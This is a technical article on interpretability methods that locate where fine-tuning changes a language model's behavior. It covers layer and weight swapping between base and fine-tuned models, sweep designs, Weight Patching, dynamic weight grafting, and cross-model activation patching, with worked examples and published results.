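Model stitching is an older way to build hybrids from two networks. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) replaces the first i layers of one image network with those of another and trains a small layer to connect them. The connecting layer can merge into its neighbor, so every hybrid keeps the original architecture. The paper claims that almost all networks trained on the same data can be joined at any layer with little loss. For layer attribution, however, a trained connector would add new weights that might learn part of the behavior.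 Zhou's hybrids need no connector because the two models share their starting coordinates.

### Seven descendants of one base model

Zhou applied the test to seven released models that started from Llama-3.1-8B, with the same 1,400 prompts and boundary. The interaction ranged from −0.54 logits for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the final version of Tulu, an instruction-following model. The models have the same architecture, so it cannot explain this range, but differences in data, objective or length of training could.

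On math prompts, OpenMath2's new late stack raised the margin by 3.43 logits when given the base model's upstream state and by 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own, an interaction of −0.15 (95% interval −0.45 to 0.13). The prompts do not explain this near-zero value, since the instruction-following models averaged an interaction of +1.67 on them. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already do enough of the mathematics and that fine-tuning mainly improved how the late layers use it. The four runs are compatible with this explanation but do not test it.

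For prompts about instructions and formats, the effects in logits were

| Model | Pure direct effect | Total direct effect | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | 1.02 | 2.07 | 1.05 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Tulu, after preference training | 1.07 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| Tulu, final | 1.04 | 2.41 | 1.37 |
| OpenMath2 | 1.41 | 1.05 | −0.36 |

OpenMath2 has the largest pure direct effect but only the fourth-largest total direct effect. Replacing late layers only inside the fine-tuned models would therefore suggest that OpenMath2's late layers contribute about half as much as Meta Instruct's. Between the last two stages of Tulu, the pure effect barely changes while the total effect grows, so the late layers' extra contribution appears only in combination with Tulu's own early layers.

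Tulu's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, so the interaction can be tracked across stages. On one fixed set of tokens, the interaction was 0.42 after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, 1.22 after training on preferences between responses, and 1.46 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The corresponding values for OLMo-2 were 0.77, 1.63 and 1.92. Each checkpoint includes the effects of all earlier stages, so the increase after preference training does not show what preference training would do to a model that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

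Zhou also trained two control LoRA adapters, one on code and one on biomedical text, both without instructions, to test whether any further training would produce an interaction. They reduced the loss on new text of the same kind by 4.66% and 4.81%, respectively. Their interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and +0.018, but the biomedical model reached +0.28 on biomedical prompts. Continued training therefore does not automatically produce a large interaction. The controls are weaker evidence about which kind of training does, because a light adapter may have changed the model too little on the common prompts for a large interaction to be possible.

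### Five base and instruction-tuned pairs

Zhou tested the five released pairs on 600 prompts covering conversation, formatting and safety. Averaged over the pairs, the new late stack added 0.76 logits after the base model's state and 2.44 after the instruction-tuned model's state. The interaction was therefore 1.68, ranging from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral.

Zhou also reports the difference between the two unmixed runs, which averaged 4.99 logits. Together with the other averages, this determines all four outputs relative to the base model:

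| | Base late stack | Instruction-tuned late stack |
|---|---|---|
| Base upstream state | 0 | 0.76 |
| Instruction-tuned upstream state | 2.55 | 4.99 |

The 2.55 in the lower left is the pure indirect effect (4.99 − 2.44). Changing only the early layers accounts for 51% of the total, changing only the late layers for 15%, and the interaction for the remaining 34%. The early layers were the larger block, at about 60% of the depth, so these shares don't measure how much the average layer on either side contributes.

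Laubrock also used weight hybrids and found that early layers made a sizable contribution. In the open model Apertus, putting the first 8 or 12 post-trained layers under the base model's upper layers produced part or all of the improvement in answers about negated statements. A change that improves a model's answers therefore need not be in its last layers.

In Zhou's pairs, replacing the late stack changed the top-ranked token in 48.6% of cases after the base model's state and in 52.9% after the instruction-tuned model's state. It moved the instruction-tuned model's own choice to first place in only 22.3% of cases after the base model's state, compared with 51.3% after the instruction-tuned model's state. So after the base model's state, the new late stack often changes the output to a token that neither model would have chosen.

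The pure direct effect depends heavily on the prompts, and even its sign can change. On a larger set dominated by factual questions and math problems, with a slightly different group of five model families, it was −1.18 logits rather than +0.76, while the interaction was +1.81. The fine-tuned late layers therefore lowered the margin when they received the base model's state but raised it by about 0.64 when they received the fine-tuned model's state.

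### Teaching the same answers with two kinds of request

Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes an interaction, so Zhou trained models that differ only in how their prompts request an answer form. One arm of the experiment is the fine-tune described at the start, which teaches four answer forms and whose prompts request each form in ordinary words. In the other arm, the prompts request each form with an invented code such as ::DAX::. Both arms use the same problems, target responses, optimizer, adapter settings and number of updates.

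Zhou decided before training to compare the interaction in the two arms. The table gives the interaction with invented codes minus the interaction with ordinary requests, in logits, for three random seeds per base model:

| Base model | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Pooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.05 | 9.50 | 4.13 | 5.56 (3.07 to 9.47) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.09 | 3.72 | 6.73 | 4.18 (2.11 to 6.70) |

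All six differences are positive, which would happen 1 time in 64 if each sign were a coin toss. Their size is much less certain, because the largest is about three times the smallest for both base models. The size of the weight changes is unlikely to explain the differences, because it was nearly the same in both arms (9.19 to 9.71 for Qwen and 10.68 to 10.84 for Llama). The models also followed the requests almost perfectly in both arms.

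This is causal evidence, which the released models could not provide. The way a prompt requests a response changes how much the early and late layers each contribute, even when training teaches the same responses. A likely reason is that the base model's early layers already distinguish a request for JSON from a request for XML, so a new late stack can use their state. The base model has never seen ::DAX::, so training has to connect it to the response somewhere in the model. The experiment does not show whether this happens in the early layers.

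The result is a difference between arms, and the interactions themselves were not always positive. In two of the three Llama runs, the interaction was negative even with invented codes. Given the difference between arms, it must have been more negative with ordinary requests. A negative interaction means that the two sets of changes overlap, as in the earlier case where either of two changes was enough for the full effect. The result therefore doesn't show that a new code always makes the late stack depend on its own early layers.

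The size of the result also depends on the comparison token, which Zhou's amended rule keeps the same in both arms. Scoring the favored token's logit alone gives a pooled difference of 4.13 for Llama, almost unchanged, but only 2.15 for Qwen, so more than half of Qwen's original difference of 5.56 comes from changes in the comparison token's logit. The direction of the result does not change in either model.

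### Testing for artifacts

A positive interaction could arise because the hybrids are broken rather than because the layers learned to work together. Mismatched coordinates could break them, but fitting a rotation on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half left the interaction unchanged, as described earlier. An unlucky choice of boundary could also be at fault, but Zhou moved the boundary from 40% of the depth to the final layer, and the interaction stayed positive at every point tested.

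If a hybrid fails because its parts are incompatible, changing gradually from one upstream state to the other might make the margin drop suddenly. Zhou found that the margin changed smoothly. Random changes of the same size as the real difference between upstream states, but with scrambled signs, produced an interaction 0.31 times as large as the real one. Zhou takes this as evidence against an artifact. It shows that most of the interaction depends on the specific difference between the states, but random changes still reproduced nearly a third of it, which is a substantial amount.

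Zhou found stronger support in a later test on five Llama descendants. The test joined the base model's early layers to the fine-tuned model's late layers at layer 29, then restored part of the missing upstream change using 256 directions estimated from other prompts. This recovered 63% of the lost margin. Random vectors recovered none, and adding the full change with its sign reversed lowered the margin by 82% of the gap. At least at this boundary, the late layers were responding to a particular change in their input.

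The choice of tokens may also inflate the interaction. At a first disagreement, the base model prefers one token and the fine-tuned model prefers the other, so the rule selects cases with a positive total effect, which tend to have larger components too. The interaction was 56% as large at disagreements picked at random from later in the same responses, and only 3% as large when the same two tokens were scored before the models disagreed. Both results confirm that disagreements differ from other positions, but neither removes the selection. The experiment with invented codes avoids it, because Zhou set the favored token in advance.

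Zhou also randomly swapped the labels of the two tokens to see how large an interaction could arise by chance. For Tulu, the observed interaction was 1.46, while 99.9% of the shuffled results were below 0.30. This makes sampling error an implausible explanation, although shuffling labels cannot detect a fault that affects every hybrid in the same way.

### From one token to a response

The test measures the choice of one token after text that both models received. To check whether the shared text matters, Zhou let one model write 4, 8 or 16 tokens by itself and applied the test wherever the models then disagreed. The interaction was 1.51 after text from the instruction-tuned models and 1.49 after text from the base models.

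Zhou extended the measurement by feeding the four runs fixed continuations and comparing the probabilities of whole sequences. Across four instruction-following Llama descendants, the interaction rose from 1.50 for the first token to 2.71 with eight more tokens. With the continuation's tokens shuffled, it was only 0.87. The effect therefore lasts beyond the start of a response, though the experimenter still chooses the text.

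A single token can affect whether the final answer is correct. On GSM8K, Zhou took points where Meta Instruct and the base model preferred different tokens, forced Meta Instruct to use one or the other, and then let it finish normally. It solved 74.9% of the problems after its own token and 71.7% after the base model's. The figures for Tulu were 80.9% and 78.4%. These runs forced a token in an otherwise normal model, so they do not show how accurate a hybrid would be.

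Zhou never let the hybrids write freely, although weight hybrids can do so. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* ran such hybrids as working speech recognizers and counted errors in the transcripts. Hybrids of the pretrained model and a checkpoint from the first few training updates often performed badly, and the worst boundary differed between models and between updates. By update 10, when the fine-tuned models were recovering from an early collapse, the errors generally varied more smoothly with the boundary. Running a hybrid freely therefore reveals damage that a margin at one token might miss, but the error rate alone cannot separate that damage from the loss of a learned skill.

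One can also cross the written text instead of the internal state. Dalton gave each of three Olmo-3 checkpoints the step-by-step reasoning of the others and asked for the final answer to an addition problem. All three answered correctly more often when given the final checkpoint's reasoning, and they did about equally well when given the same reasoning. The text is the mediator, and most of the improvement passes through it. The experiment does not show which layers produced that improvement, because all layers helped to write the text.

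Zhou's evidence is also limited to dense models, which use all of their weights for every token, and the controlled experiment covers only two of them. Mixture-of-experts models would need additional controls because a change in the state passed from earlier layers can send a token to different experts.

### What a boundary cannot show about one layer

In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou's late stack contains 13 layers. The pure direct effect of 3.43 logits is the combined result of their weight changes, so it could come from one layer, from all of them, or from large effects that partly cancel.

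Measurements inside the fine-tuned model do not settle this. In four of the pairs, the MLP blocks contributed an average of −0.09 logits toward the instruction-tuned model's token in early layers, 0.14 in middle layers and 0.99 in late layers, which suggests that the late blocks learned the behavior. But substituting only the late MLP updates into the base model raised the margin by just 0.004, so the late blocks could not produce their large contribution from the base model's state.

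Moving the boundary later does not divide the result among layers either, because the layers removed from the late stack then help to produce the upstream state. With only the last three layers in the late stack, the interaction was 52% as large as with the full stack. With only the last layer, it was 23% as large, but this is not the last layer's share of the result.

Comparing hybrids with neighboring boundaries isolates one layer's weight change, but in a model that mixes base and fine-tuned weights. For example, a hybrid with base weights through layer 18 differs from one with base weights through layer 19 only in layer 19. Subtracting their margins gives the effect of layer 19's weight change when all earlier layers have base weights and all later ones have fine-tuned weights. A sweep over all boundaries is therefore a sequential attribution that updates the layers from last to first,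 or from first to last if the early layers have the fine-tuned weights. As described earlier, a layer's measured effect can differ between the two sequences. For a layer in the middle of a deep model, neither sequence includes a run in which only that layer has fine-tuned weights.

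## Swapping one layer's weights at a time

Zhou's crossing test splits a model into early layers and a late stack. To test a single layer, an experimenter can put one fine-tuned layer into the base model, revert one layer of the fine-tuned model to its base weights, or move the boundary one layer at a time. All three designs swap the same weights for a given layer, but they can give it different scores because the other layers' weights differ between designs.

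### Put in, take out or sweep

Let Y(S) be the margin on a prompt when the layers in the set S have fine-tuned weights and all other layers have base weights. In a model with n layers, the designs measure these quantities for layer l:

put-in gain = Y(only l) − Y(none)

take-out loss = Y(all) − Y(all except l)

first-to-last step = Y(1 to l) − Y(1 to l−1)

last-to-first step = Y(l to n) − Y(l+1 to n)

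The steps of a sweep add up exactly to the total effect. To see why, write Y_l for the margin when the first l layers have fine-tuned weights, so that Y_0 belongs to the base model and Y_n to the fine-tuned model. The sum of the first-to-last steps is

(Y_1 − Y_0) + (Y_2 − Y_1) + … + (Y_n − Y_(n−1)) = Y_n − Y_0

The sum telescopes because each intermediate margin is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the first and last margins. This holds even if the layers interact and the network is nonlinear. However, the sweep must cover every weight that training changed, so if fine-tuning also altered the token embeddings, the final normalization or the unembedding matrix, they need their own steps.

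In the two-layer example, the four possible outputs are 3, 4.5 (only layer 1 new), 4 (only layer 2 new) and 6. The designs give

| Design | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put in | 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2.5 |
| Take out | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Sweep, first to last | 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 | 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 | 3 |
| Sweep, last to first | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 |

The put-in gain is what a layer's update does by itself, and the take-out loss is what reverting it would undo. A sweep step is harder to interpret because it measures a layer's update in a partly updated model. Training changes all the layers together, so neither sweep order is the true one. An analyst running a correct sweep could report that layer 1 accounts for 50% or 67% of the total effect, depending on the order.

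Running both the put-in and take-out designs gives more than either alone. For any layer,

take-out loss − put-in gain = Y(all) − Y(all except l) − Y(only l) + Y(none)

The right-hand side is the interaction between layer l's weight change and the weight changes of all the other layers, treated as one block. It is 0.5 for both layers in the example. A large value means the layer's effect depends heavily on the rest of the fine-tune, but it does not show which other layers are involved.

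Running all four designs on a 32-layer model requires 124 different models, including the two unmixed ones. Testing every combination of old and new layers would require more than 4 billion.

### A sweep through the start of training

The steps of the telescoping sum always add up to the correct total, but individual steps can be misleading. Suppose a speech recognizer gets 10% of characters wrong both before and after a few training updates, while a hybrid with the boundary after layer 12 gets 80% wrong. A sweep then attributes a 70-point increase in error to the first 12 layers and a 70-point decrease to the remaining layers. These add up to the correct total of zero, but they reflect a mismatch between the two halves of the hybrid and are little evidence of what either half learned.

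*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* shows how common such mismatches can be early in training. The experimenters fine-tuned the text decoders of three speech models on 250,000 recordings in five Chinese dialects, at three learning rates. They made more than 5,000 hybrids by combining weights from the pretrained model with weights from the checkpoint after each of the first 10 updates, and had each hybrid transcribe 5,000 test recordings.

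At the lowest learning rate, 0.00001, the error curves were generally smooth from one boundary to the next, especially in the model FireRed-LLM. At 0.0001, FireRed-LLM's errors peaked at update 5 and Qwen3-ASR's at update 3 before both models recovered, and the hybrids from this period showed strong mismatches. At 0.001, the mismatch extended across the whole network, and replacing any one region with pretrained layers did not consistently restore recognition.

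For this last group, there may be no useful answer to which layer caused the failure, even though a sweep would still assign a number to every layer. Researchers who use sweeps should therefore plot the whole curve, including both ends, because a hybrid that performs worse than both unmixed models suggests that the steps on either side of it are unreliable.

### Blocks with too little effect to divide

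The opposite problem occurs when swapping barely changes the result. Zhao and colleagues exchanged blocks of layers between base and instruction-tuned models and tested the hybrids on several benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, replacing the first 20% of layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last 20% lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003.

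Zhao and colleagues call these changes marginal, but they find that replacing the middle layers consistently does the least harm across datasets and models. They suggest that the middle layers depend less on their neighbors and hold most of what fine-tuning added.

The MMLU differences are too small to support that. The full test has about 14,000 questions, so 0.001 is 14 questions and 0.003 is 42. If a swap changed the correctness of only 3% of answers, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, chance would typically move the total by about 20 questions. A pattern that recurs on other benchmarks is somewhat better evidence, but the effects are still very small. MMLU is also a poor choice because it mostly tests knowledge from pretraining. Dividing an effect among layers requires a behavior that fine-tuning changed a lot, so that the total effect is large enough to divide.

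### Weight Patching: one head or neuron at a time

Sun and colleagues applied the put-in design to individual attention heads and MLP neurons, which are smaller units than a layer, and called the method Weight Patching. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The prompts contained instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters or avoiding commas.

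Sun and colleagues first had to decide which weights belong to each component. A neuron in these models has three sets of weights. Its gate and up weights determine which inputs activate it and how strongly, and its down weights determine what it writes to the residual stream. They swap all three together. For an attention head, they swap only the query weights, which determine what the head looks for, and the output weights, which convert the head's result into what it writes to the residual stream. They leave out the key and value weights because several heads share them in many models, so swapping them for one head would also change the others.

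Instruction-following is difficult to score from a single token, since a response can begin correctly and break the rule later. Scoring whole responses would be slow and unstable. Sun and colleagues instead score an internal state, in these steps:

1. Run the instruction-tuned model on more than 400 pairs of prompts for each type of instruction, where the two prompts in a pair differ only in whether they contain the instruction.
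2. At each layer, average the difference between the two residual streams at a fixed token position. This gives a direction that represents the instruction.
3. Add each layer's direction to the base model's residual stream, and choose the layer where doing so best restores the behavior. This anchor layer was layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the next and 27 of 40 in the largest.
4. Score any model M on prompt x by the similarity F(M, x) between its residual stream at the anchor layer and the chosen direction.

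The score of component c is the share of the gap between the two models that its new weights close:

recovery of c = average over prompts of [F(base with new c, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(fine-tuned, x) − F(base, x)]

Recovery is a layer's put-in gain divided by the total effect. If the score is the output, recovery in the two-layer example would be 50% for layer 1 and 33% for layer 2.

The internal score makes thousands of comparisons possible, but it can't detect the effects of components after the anchor layer. Their recovery is always zero, whatever training did to their weights, because the model computes the anchor state before reaching them. Sun and colleagues therefore score these later components by how close they bring the base model's next-token probabilities to those of the instruction-tuned model. They also found usable directions for only six types of instruction in their benchmark,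 so the results may not apply to instructions that the model represents less simply.

### Estimating a swap from a gradient

The largest of the three models has over 550,000 MLP neurons, and an exact test needs a separate hybrid for each. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate the numerator of the recovery formula with a first-order approximation:

F(base with new c, x) − F(base, x) ≈ Σ_p Δw_p · ∂F(base, x)/∂w_p

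The sum runs over the weights p of component c. Each term multiplies a weight's change by the slope of the score with respect to that weight, measured in the base model. One backward pass computes these slopes for every weight, as it does in ordinary training.

In the two-layer example, the output is (1 + u)(1 + v). The slope with respect to u is 1 + v = 1.5, and u rises by 1, so the estimate for layer 1 is 1.5. The slope with respect to v is 1 + u = 2, and v rises by 0.5, so the estimate for layer 2 is 1. Both match the put-in gains exactly because the output is linear in each weight when the other is held fixed. The estimates sum to 2.5, which leaves out the interaction, as the exact put-in design does.

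A real component has many weights that change together, and the first-order estimate of their combined effect is more accurate when the changes are small. For example, suppose a simplified neuron's write is the product of its gate, up and down values, each initially 1. If all three rise by 10%, the write increases by 0.331, close to the estimate of 0.3. If all three double, the write increases by 7, but the estimate is only 3.

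To measure its accuracy, Sun and colleagues compared the highest-ranked components under the estimate with those under exact swaps, averaged over the six types of instruction:

| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Time for exact neuron swaps | Time for neuron estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 8B | 67.5% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
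| Llama 13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The 49% overlap is far better than chance, since two random sets of 1,000 neurons from the largest model would share about two. But the estimate still missed about half of the most important neurons. Sun and colleagues recommend using the estimate as a filter, then testing the highest-ranked components with exact swaps. This removes false positives but cannot recover components that the filter discarded.

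### Sources, routes and execution

Sun and colleagues also scored the same components by copying their activations from the instruction-tuned model into the base model. For the instruction to write in capitals, the components with the highest activation scores were mainly attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while those with the highest weight scores were mainly neurons in early layers. The two groups had limited overlap.

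Disabling a few of the heads with the highest activation scores sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons with the highest weight scores reduced it even more, and restoring them recovered much more. After the anchor layer, restoring heads again had little effect, while restoring neurons recovered a large part of the behavior.

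From this, Sun and colleagues infer a three-stage hierarchy in which neurons in early layers produce the new signal, heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and neurons in later layers turn it into text. On this account, the middle heads matter mostly for the signal they receive from earlier layers, since their activations carry it but their own new weights cannot create it.

To check that the early neurons feed the middle heads, they took the 20 heads with the highest activation scores and found the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supported each one. They compared these neurons with the ones that Weight Patching had ranked highest:

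| Model | Overlap for the best-matching head | Average overlap for all 20 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 8B | 57% | 34% |
| Llama 13B | 54% | 37% |

These are averages over the six types of instruction, and the best single case was 77.5%, for capitals in the smallest model. The overlap supports the hierarchy less than it may seem to, because both rankings multiply weight changes by slopes of the same anchor score, so some agreement would occur even if the heads had no special role. The tests that disabled and restored components are stronger evidence.

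The choice of weights may also exaggerate the contrast between heads and neurons. Swapping a neuron replaces all of its weights, but swapping a head leaves out the value weights, which determine the content that attention retrieves. If training changed that content, the method would not attribute the change to any head. Testing the conclusion that heads mainly route signals therefore requires swapping the key and value weights too, at least for whole groups of heads.

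Testing components one at a time can make each look unimportant even when they matter together. When Sun and colleagues disabled more and more of the early neurons, performance collapsed abruptly after a fairly small number, although no single neuron accounted for the behavior.

### When either of two changes is enough

Redundancy is the simplest reason for such a failure. Take the earlier case in which the margin is 3 with neither of two changes and 6 with one or both, and suppose that the changes are in two different layers:

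| Design | Layer A (earlier) | Layer B (later) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put in | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Take out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep, first to last | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sweep, last to first | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Unlike the other two designs, each sweep gives the correct total, but it assigns all of it to whichever layer it updates first. An experimenter can discover the redundancy only by reverting both layers together, which lowers the margin to 3.

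This requires swapping arbitrary groups of weights, a method Panigrahi and colleagues introduced in 2023 as grafting. They searched for a small set of parameters whose fine-tuned values, when copied into the base model, recovered the fine-tuned model's performance.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, let the choice vary between tokens. Their rule for component c at token position t is

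weights of c at t = base weights if γ_c(t) = 0, fine-tuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1

The software processes the prompt one token at a time, loading the chosen weights for each token and saving the resulting keys and values so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones that the model processed with different weights. In the imaginary JSON model, using layer 5's new weights only on the words that request JSON would produce the whole effect, and using them only on the last token would produce none. An ordinary swap changes layer 5 at every position, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

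### Two routes to a newly learned fact

Nief and colleagues used this method to find where models retrieve facts they learned in fine-tuning. They trained four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on descriptions of 1,000 invented films, each co-starring two real actors. A typical test prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". A model passed if the first token of the co-star's name was among its five most likely next tokens.

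They expected two possible routes. In the first, which they call enrichment, the model adds the co-star information to the residual stream while it reads the first actor's name, and later tokens retrieve it by attention. In the second, called recall, the model looks up the co-star only at the last token, just before it answers. The experimenters tested the routes by using fine-tuned weights in all layers, but only at the tokens in question:

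| Tokens with fine-tuned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly that of the fully fine-tuned model |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma; much lower in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| All tokens except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |
| All tokens except the last | Near zero in three models, but much higher in GPT-2 XL |

The first row tests sufficiency by putting fine-tuned weights into an otherwise unchanged base model. The third row is the complementary test, which reverts the same positions and leaves everything else fine-tuned. Together they are good evidence that the two routes account for nearly all of the behavior.

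In GPT-2 XL, reverting only the last token left the model able to answer many of the questions. The result fell to near zero only when the experimenters also reverted the name. Nief and colleagues think that tokens between the name and the end of the prompt can also extract the fact from an enriched name and pass it on. Reverting the name removed the information those tokens relied on. Testing both together matters because the first result alone could suggest that training had taught the last token nothing useful.

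To find the layers behind the recall route, they had to separate knowledge of a particular fact from the general skill of naming co-stars. They used the reversal curse, the tendency of a model trained on "A starred with B" to fail when the question begins with B. They trained one model on both directions of the facts and another on only one, so the latter learned the skill but could not answer the reversed questions. In Gemma and Llama, they then copied weights from the first model into the second at the last token. Copying the attention output matrices and MLP blocks in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the accuracy. Leaving out the output matrices reduced accuracy by 29%.

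This comes close to attributing a specific kind of knowledge to particular layers, but only for the recall route and for simple facts. When Nief and colleagues trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, the two positions together still recovered nearly all of the performance, but each route alone was weaker. The separate routes were also weaker after training with a lower learning rate. The amount of redundancy between the routes may therefore depend on how intensively the developer trained the model.

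Near-zero accuracy in a hybrid can also have more than one cause. Nief and colleagues report that some hybrids put most of their probability on common words such as "the", which they interpret as uncertainty caused by mixing the weights. Such a hybrid may contain some of the new knowledge but not rank the correct name in its top five. Measuring the margin between the correct name and a wrong name would reveal partial knowledge that this pass-or-fail score misses.

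### Auditing a medical update

The designs can disagree just as sharply on a released model. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examined two general models and the medical specialists that developers had made from them: Gemma 3 and MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 and HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7 billion. The specialists answered more of 1,810 medical multiple-choice questions correctly, by 153 questions for MedGemma and 82 for HuatuoGPT-o1. The audit measured what share of this gain each hybrid kept:

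retention = (hybrid's accuracy − base accuracy) / (specialist's accuracy − base accuracy)

Putting all of the specialist's attention and MLP matrices into the base model gave a retention of 0.974 for MedGemma and 1.183 for HuatuoGPT-o1. The HuatuoGPT-o1 hybrid did slightly better than the specialist, which also has changes in other weights, such as those for normalization. However, the 95% interval for its retention, from 0.962 to 1.547, includes 1, which would be exact agreement.

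The audit then swapped one type of matrix at a time across all layers of the Qwen model. These units cut across the layers, but the logic of the swaps is the same. Converted from retention to questions, the results are

| Matrix type | Gain when put in alone | Loss when left out |
|---|---|---|
| MLP down | 42 | 2 |
| MLP up | 36 | 0 |
| MLP gate | 30 | 3 |
| Attention output | 15 | 8 |
| Attention value | 5 | 6 |
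| Attention query | 1 | 3 |
| Attention key | −3 | 7 |
| Sum | 126 | 29 |

Inserting all the matrix types together gained 97 questions. The gains from inserting each type alone add up to more than that, and the losses from leaving each one out add up to much less, as with redundant layers. The down matrices alone produced half of the specialist's gain, yet leaving them out lost only two questions. The losses are too small to rank reliably, so the attention output matrices' first place in that column means little, but the differences between the gains and the losses are much larger.

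Part of this redundancy probably comes from measuring accuracy. A question counts as correct once the right option has the highest score, so increasing its margin further doesn't affect accuracy. Applying every weight change at half strength already produced 86% of the gain in Gemma and 87% in Qwen. If half of the update is enough for most questions, removing one-seventh of the matrix types will reduce the gain only slightly. The effects of the same swaps might look closer to additive if measured by margin.

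The audit also tested whether MLP blocks as a family explain the medical gain. In Gemma, putting in all the MLP matrices retained 0.699 of it, and putting in all the attention matrices retained 0.359. But the MLP matrices hold 83% of the parameters that the experimenters swapped, so they might do better simply because there are more of them. To check, the experimenters drew 10 random sets of matrices matched to the MLP family in one respect at a time:

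| Set of matrices | Retention in Gemma | Retention in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP matrices | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random, same number of parameters | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random, same squared size of weight change | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| Random, same number of matrices | 0.437 | 0.680 |

Random sets with as many parameters did better than the MLP family in both models. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* concludes that the medical gain has no unique home in the MLP blocks. This is reasonable, but the random sets overlap with the MLP family. Attention matrices hold only 17% of the parameters in Gemma, so any random set as large as the MLP family must include at least 80% of the MLP parameters. The comparison shows that some attention matrices can replace a fraction of the MLP matrices without loss, but not how well the model would do without the MLP changes. An experimenter testing a single layer can avoid this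 overlap by comparing it with other layers of the same size.

Rolling a family back to its base weights doesn't provide that missing test when there are only two families, because rolling back attention produces the same hybrid as putting in the MLP matrices alone. For Gemma, both results are 0.699. By the audit's formulas, the two results should also match for Qwen, but the put-in result is 1.024 and the roll-back result is 0.756, a difference of 22 questions. This may be because the roll-backs started from the complete specialist, including its other changed weights. Comparing hybrids that should be identical is an easy way to find such discrepancies.

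The roll-backs are more informative about repair. Both specialists had become worse on some nonmedical tests, and the experimenters measured how much of this loss each roll-back recovered:

| Family rolled back | Medical gain kept, Gemma | Other losses recovered, Gemma | Medical gain kept, Qwen | Other losses recovered, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 70% | 28% | 76% | 39% |
| MLP | 36% | 59% | 29% | 99% |

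The recovery figures for Gemma are uncertain because they rest on small declines in a few tests. The Qwen result is clearer, with 95% intervals of 80 to 123% for the MLP roll-back and 21 to 60% for the attention roll-back. Reverting the MLP matrices therefore undoes more of the specialist's side effects than reverting the attention matrices, but it also removes about 70% of the intended medical gain.

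## Copying activations from one model into the other

The audit of the medical specialists moved weights between models and let each hybrid compute its own activations. Cross-model activation patching leaves the weights unchanged and copies activations from one model's run into the other's. Many published claims about where a fine-tuned behavior is located rely on this method, and how far those claims hold depends on what a copied activation contains.

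### The procedure

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and store an activation, which can be one attention head's output, a layer's write, or the whole residual stream at a boundary.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt and record its margin.
3. Run the base model again, replace the matching activation with the stored one at the chosen token positions, and let the later layers continue with their base weights.
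4. Divide the gain in margin by the total effect to get the recovery, as for a weight swap.

Copying activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one measures how much of the behavior disappears. If the model generates text, the experimenter also has to decide whether to copy activations only at the prompt's tokens or also at each token it generates.

The amount recovered also depends on where in the head the activation is copied. In one *Specialist Mediators* test, fine-tuning changed only three known heads of a small transformer, yet copying the best set of three heads recovered just 71% of the gain. The copy replaced each head's result before its output matrix, which kept its base weights, so the copy left out any change fine-tuning had made to that matrix.

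### What a copied activation contains

Copying a layer's write from the fine-tuned model into the base model transfers the change due to the layer's own weights, the change inherited from earlier layers, and the interaction between the two. In the two-layer example, copying layer 2's write raises the base model's output from 3 to 5, while swapping in layer 2's fine-tuned weight raises it to 4. The inherited change and the interaction each contribute 0.5 to the difference.

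| Copied into the base model | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1's write | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Layer 2's write | 5 | 2 |
| Both writes | 6 | 3 |
| Whole stream after layer 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Whole stream after layer 2 | 6 | 3 |

The gains from copying the two writes separately add up to 3.5, but copying both together gains only 3, because both separate gains include the inherited 0.5. *Specialist Mediators* derives the same double counting for any components on the same path. It therefore uses single-component scores only to rank candidates, then measures the recovery of whole sets directly.

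The same paper proves that if training changed only certain components, copying all of their outputs reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. The converse is false, because copying at a layer that training did not change, such as layer 20 of the imaginary JSON model, can also recover much of the behavior.

A copied residual stream includes the output of every earlier layer. Copying the stream after the last layer transfers the effects of all fine-tuning changes except those to the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, so it recovers nearly the whole change in behavior in any model, regardless of which layers fine-tuning changed.

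### Small sets that recover most of a gain

*Specialist Mediators* applied the method to Pythia-410M, a small language model, after fine-tuning it separately on three sets of questions. One set, PubMedQA, consists of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. The candidate mediators were 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks, and the outcome was the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer.

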